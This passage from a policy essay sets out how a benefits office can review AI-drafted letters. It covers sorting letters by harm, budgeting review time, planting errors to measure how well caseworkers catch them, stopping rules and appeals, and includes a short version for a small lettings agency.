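The office starts by deciding whether it needs a language model. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments with US benefits rules in which chatbots had mixed results and often risked giving wrong information in a confident tone. Models converted policy into code more successfully when the policy's logic was simple. But fixed templates can already handle the simplest letters, so the office may have fewer uses for the model than the supplier suggests. The office should also count review time, because the model saves nothing if checking a draft properly takes as long as writing the letter. If a caseworker needs 25 minutes to write a refusal and 15 to check a draft properly, the model saves ten minutes.

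Next, the office sorts its letters by the harm a mistake would do. Suppose 1,000 a month are refusals or debt notices, where a mistake can lead to someone losing their home. Another 1,000 state an entitlement or a duty, like the reply to the woman whose son has moved back in. The remaining 8,000 are routine, such as acknowledgements and appointment times. A letter's subject determines its group, and a letter that fits two groups goes into the more serious one.

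U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* advises food assistance agencies to concentrate on errors large enough to count in their official error rate. An error that changes a benefit by $10 to $20 is too small to count. This focus makes sense for a state trying to avoid federal penalties, but the benefits office should count the loss to the claimant. Even a routine request for payslips can lead to a wrongful refusal if it gives the wrong deadline, so software should insert the date or a caseworker should check it.

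The office then tests the staff and the tool together. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing the tool alone is not enough. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions each about food assistance rules. A control group of 31 answered unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers set the accuracy of the suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

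Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. With suggestions that were 80% to 93% accurate, they reached 73%, and with nearly perfect suggestions only 76%. An office that had tested only the chatbot would have expected far better results. Wrong suggestions also cut accuracy by two thirds on the easiest questions. Because the control group had no suggestions, this drop shows that the chatbot misled people who would otherwise have known the answer. The trial in Pakistan could not establish this.

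The exact figures won't apply to the benefits office because the questions were deliberately difficult and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. But the office can copy the design, using 150 closed cases for which senior caseworkers have agreed on the correct letter. Staff write some letters unaided, review correct drafts for others, and review drafts with planted errors for the rest. The office goes ahead only if the reviewed letters are at least as accurate as those staff write themselves, given the error rate it expects from the model.

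It should repeat the test after about three months, because habits change. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers' use of a chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Reviewers' attention to drafts could decline too.

### Who checks which letters, and for how long

The simplest staffing plan gives a caseworker two minutes for each letter. That takes about 333 hours a month, or a little over two full-time posts at 150 hours each. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Payment Accuracy* (2025) mentions a US state's "2-4-Q" ("two minutes for quality") checklist, which reminds staff to confirm that they have completed every required step. Two minutes may be enough for that check, but probably not for reopening a file.

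Evidence on longer checks comes from a Los Angeles court, where staff attorneys have about four minutes to review each request for a default judgment. These are mostly judgments against people who did not respond when a company sued them over a debt. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller sum, and 32% needed corrections before the judgment was granted. The audit's research assistants averaged 14 minutes a case, and each file had about 55 pages. More time alone might not have helped the attorneys as much, because the assistants also had detailed guidelines and three of them assessed each case.

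Checking a few facts is quicker. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* cites a state where experienced staff took less than five minutes per case to check income alone and about seven and a half minutes to check other parts too.

The benefits office could therefore allow 15 minutes for a caseworker to review each refusal or debt notice. She reads the file and writes down her decision before she sees the AI draft. For other entitlement letters, she checks the names, amounts, deadlines and rules. Routine letters go out automatically, and a senior caseworker reads a sample afterwards.

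| Work | Letters a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of refusals and debt notices | 1,000 | 15 | 250 |
| Short check of other entitlement letters | 1,000 | 3 | 50 |
| Random sample of routine letters | 300 | 5 | 25 |
| Second reading of a random sample of checked refusals and debt notices | 50 | 15 | 13 |
| Writing and reviewing drafts with planted errors | 50 | 19 | 16 |
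| Total | | | about 353 |

The plan takes 20 hours more than spending two minutes on every letter, which costs about £400 extra at £20 an hour. To compare the results, suppose 3% of the drafts in each group are wrong, a short check catches 40% of errors and a full check catches 80%.

| Letters | Wrong drafts | Loss from each error | Caught with two minutes for all | Caught with the sorted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
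| Refusals and debt notices | 30 | £2,000 | 12 | 24 |
| Other entitlement letters | 30 | £200 | 12 | 12 |
| Routine letters | 240 | £10 | 96 | 0 before sending |
| Loss avoided | | | £27,360 | £50,400 |

Under the sorted plan, caseworkers catch 36 errors instead of 120, but the office avoids nearly twice the loss. The 80% catch rate for the full check is a guess, but the sorted plan still comes out ahead as long as that rate is above about 42%. The result depends much more on the assumption that wrong refusals cause far greater losses than wrong routine letters.

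The EDPS recommends training reviewers with cases in which the system failed, and cites research suggesting that experiencing failures directly can reduce automation bias. A second reader also checks new caseworkers' refusals, as happens with new staff's cases in some US states. The second reader should decide without knowing what the caseworker decided, so that she doesn't simply agree.

Caseworkers need authority they can use in daily work, so they may reject a draft without asking a manager, and managers set no targets for the number of approvals. The National Governors Association's *SNAP Payment Accuracy* summarises work in three US states where high productivity expectations could conflict with case quality. Most payment errors there came from system-wide problems, such as software that made documents easy to miss, rather than from individual caseworkers.

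### The source beside each sentence

A caseworker can use her 15 minutes better if she doesn't have to search for every fact. For each sentence, the software should first find the relevant passage in the file or the rules, then write the sentence from it and show the two side by side. If it finds no passage, it should leave a visible gap for the caseworker to fill.

Worledge and colleagues built a similar tool for the Los Angeles court and tested it with 66 law students. It assessed each legal requirement and cited passages from the case file. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement than those who worked without it. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search many documents. The comparison does not separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the advice. A tool that gave the same advice without sources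 might have saved as much time but misled more people.

The number of facts a reviewer looks up also matters. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts for planted errors in company figures. It caught a third of them when it could look up one line of the source, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may perform differently, but they also can't check a figure against a source line they haven't read.

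Citations do not help with missing sentences, so the screen also lists what each kind of letter must contain.

### Measuring the check and stopping the system

Each month, the office mixes 25 drafts with known errors into the refusals and debt notices, and another 25 into the other entitlement letters. The software must stop these drafts from being sent, even if a caseworker approves them.

Airports have long used this method. Many insert recorded X-ray images of threats into real baggage scans to measure how well screeners detect them, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that neither software nor people catch.

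The test should count how often caseworkers correct the draft, as well as how often they suspect an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They recognised 44% of the planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct outputs, but seldom changed their own ratings in either case. They may have been right not to, since the errors were in the AI's ratings. In a benefits office, however, an error that the caseworker notices but leaves in the draft still reaches the claimant.

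Checking a random sample of the real letters shows how often they are wrong. US states already check food assistance this way, each reviewing about 1,000 cases a year, according to *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) from APHSA, an association of human services agencies. State auditors reopen the file and interview the household again. The benefits office could also phone some of the people in its sample, which might reveal facts missing from the file, such as the son's illness.

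The office fixes the results that will stop the system before it sees any results, because managers who depend on the system will find reasons to continue. Three rules might be enough:

- If caseworkers correct 15 or fewer of the 25 planted errors in refusals and debt notices, the office stops using AI for those letters.
- If the sample of 300 routine letters contains 17 or more errors, it stops automatic sending.
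- If anyone finds an invented rule or a wrong appeal deadline, it stops that type of letter the same day and searches for others with the same mistake.

The thresholds allow for chance. If the true detection rate is 80%, caseworkers will correct 15 or fewer of the 25 errors in about one month in 58. If the rate has fallen to 50%, this happens in almost nine months out of ten. The rule for routine letters reacts more slowly. At the expected error rate of 3%, it gives a false alarm in about one month in a hundred, but if the error rate doubles to 6%, it has about a 63% chance of stopping the system in any one month.

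Stopping must also be practical. If caseworkers need 25 minutes to write each refusal or debt notice themselves, 1,000 letters take 417 hours instead of 250. An office without staff to cover the difference will be tempted to ignore its own rule. It should arrange cover in advance and name the manager who can stop the system.

### After the letter has gone

For each letter, the office records the draft, its sources, the final text and any planned checks. For letters that a person reviews, it also records when the reviewer opened the file, what she decided and what she changed. When a wrong letter reaches a resident, staff report it as an incident, correct it and look for anyone else affected. The contract requires the supplier to keep the previous version of the model available and to announce changes in time for the office to repeat its tests. It also bars the supplier from altering text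 after approval.

Every refusal gives the reason, the deadline for an appeal and a phone number. A different caseworker decides the appeal within ten working days, and the office does not collect a disputed debt in the meantime. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that explanations should give the actual reasons for a decision, not a justification written afterwards to discourage appeals. A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any outcome, so the decision the caseworker wrote before seeing the draft is a better basis for the explanation.

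The claimant also has to understand the letter. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that people navigating US food assistance struggled with the bureaucratic language of decision letters. The office could ask a few claimants to read a draft and explain what they would do next.

Even a good appeal process will miss many errors. Worledge and colleagues report that only 6% of people sued over debts in the Los Angeles court respond. The office should use what it learns from appeals to improve its tests, but it can't treat a lack of appeals as evidence that its letters are right.

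### How well the evidence supports each element

| Element | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use AI | Case reports, such as Robodebt | They do not show how often an earlier decision would have prevented harm |
| Sort letters by harm | Judgement | The savings depend on assumed losses |
| Test staff and tool together | Experiment by Gosciak and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions, not letters |
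| Choose where a person stands | Experiment on dividing fact-checks between people and AI | It counted all errors equally |
| Set review time | Workplace data from Los Angeles | No direct comparison of different time limits |
| Train reviewers on failures | Experiment cited by the EDPS | It concerned process control, not text |
| Give authority to refuse | Case reports, such as Poland's job centres | Workload and training were also poor |
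| Link claims to sources | Experiment by Worledge and colleagues | It tested citations and advice together |
| Plant errors | Workplace practice at airports | Threats in scans differ from errors in text |
| Check random samples | Workplace data from US food assistance | Samples find errors after the harm |
| Fix stopping rules | Judgement | The thresholds are untested |
| Keep logs, report incidents and bind the supplier | Case reports, such as Deloitte's and PocketOS's | They show what was missing, not how well these measures work |
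| Offer a quick appeal | Judgement | Many people never object |

Some measures are worth including despite a low rating. Stopping rules, for example, rest on judgement but take almost no time to write. The full check takes 250 of the 353 hours, and there is little evidence for spending 15 minutes on each letter, so the office should test this first by comparing detection rates at eight and 15 minutes.

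### Cost, delay and false assurance

Managers may not have enough staff hours for all this. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* describes reviewing every case as neither feasible nor sustainable, and suggests targeting a smaller group and then checking whether the reviews were worth the time. The sorted plan does this in about the same number of hours as a quick look at every letter. If the office doesn't have those hours either, it should have the model draft fewer kinds of letter.

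Better targeting might reduce the cost further. In the simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, review based on risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as review that also used AI flags pointing to specific discrepancies. But part of that saving comes from assuming that checking a flag takes half as long as an ordinary check and succeeds more often. Flags also can't reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned.

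Delay is a more serious objection, because even a small shortage of staff creates a growing queue. With 20 working days a month, the office has 50 refusals and debt notices to check each day, which takes 12.5 hours. If two caseworkers each have six hours a day for this, they finish 48. After a year, 480 letters are waiting, and some of the people affected can't appeal because they don't yet know the decision. According to the simulation study, extra review could also slow approvals and lead to burdensome requests for documents. The office should publish its waiting times, pay approved claims without waiting for the letter, and move staff to the queue when it passes an agreed length.

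The EDPS warns that human oversight can give a false sense of security and let flawed systems operate while appearing to be under control. A long framework could make this worse, since an office with logs, tests and a training programme looks careful whether or not its reviewers catch errors. Publishing the detection rate would help, but managers could raise it by planting easy errors, so someone outside the department should choose the errors from real letters and successful appeals.

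Testing reviewers cannot correct an unjust rule, though, such as Robodebt's averaging of income. The EDPS therefore wants public evaluation and approval before deployment as well as oversight afterwards. In the benefits office, lawyers and benefit recipients would examine the rules before the model drafts any letters.

### A version for a small firm

A lettings agency with five employees that sends 200 AI-drafted emails a month needs only a page of rules. The owner lists the emails that someone must check against the tenancy file before sending, such as rent demands, refusals of repairs and anything about a deposit. Checking 40 of these at five minutes each would take a little over three hours a month. The agency uses fixed text for fees and notice periods.

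A colleague also reads 20 of the other emails each month, which takes about an hour. If all 20 are correct, the agency can rule out only an error rate above about 14%. After six months without an error, it can rule out a rate above about 2.5%, provided nothing important has changed. Every few months, someone plants five errors in the drafts. Even if the reviewer finds all five, her true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, so the exercise is more useful as practice than as measurement.

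The agency probably can't negotiate its own contract with a large supplier, but it can turn off automatic sending, deny the tool access to the bank account and keep a separate copy of its records. If a tenant receives a wrong rent demand, the owner phones the tenant to correct it, and staff write rent demands themselves until they know what went wrong.
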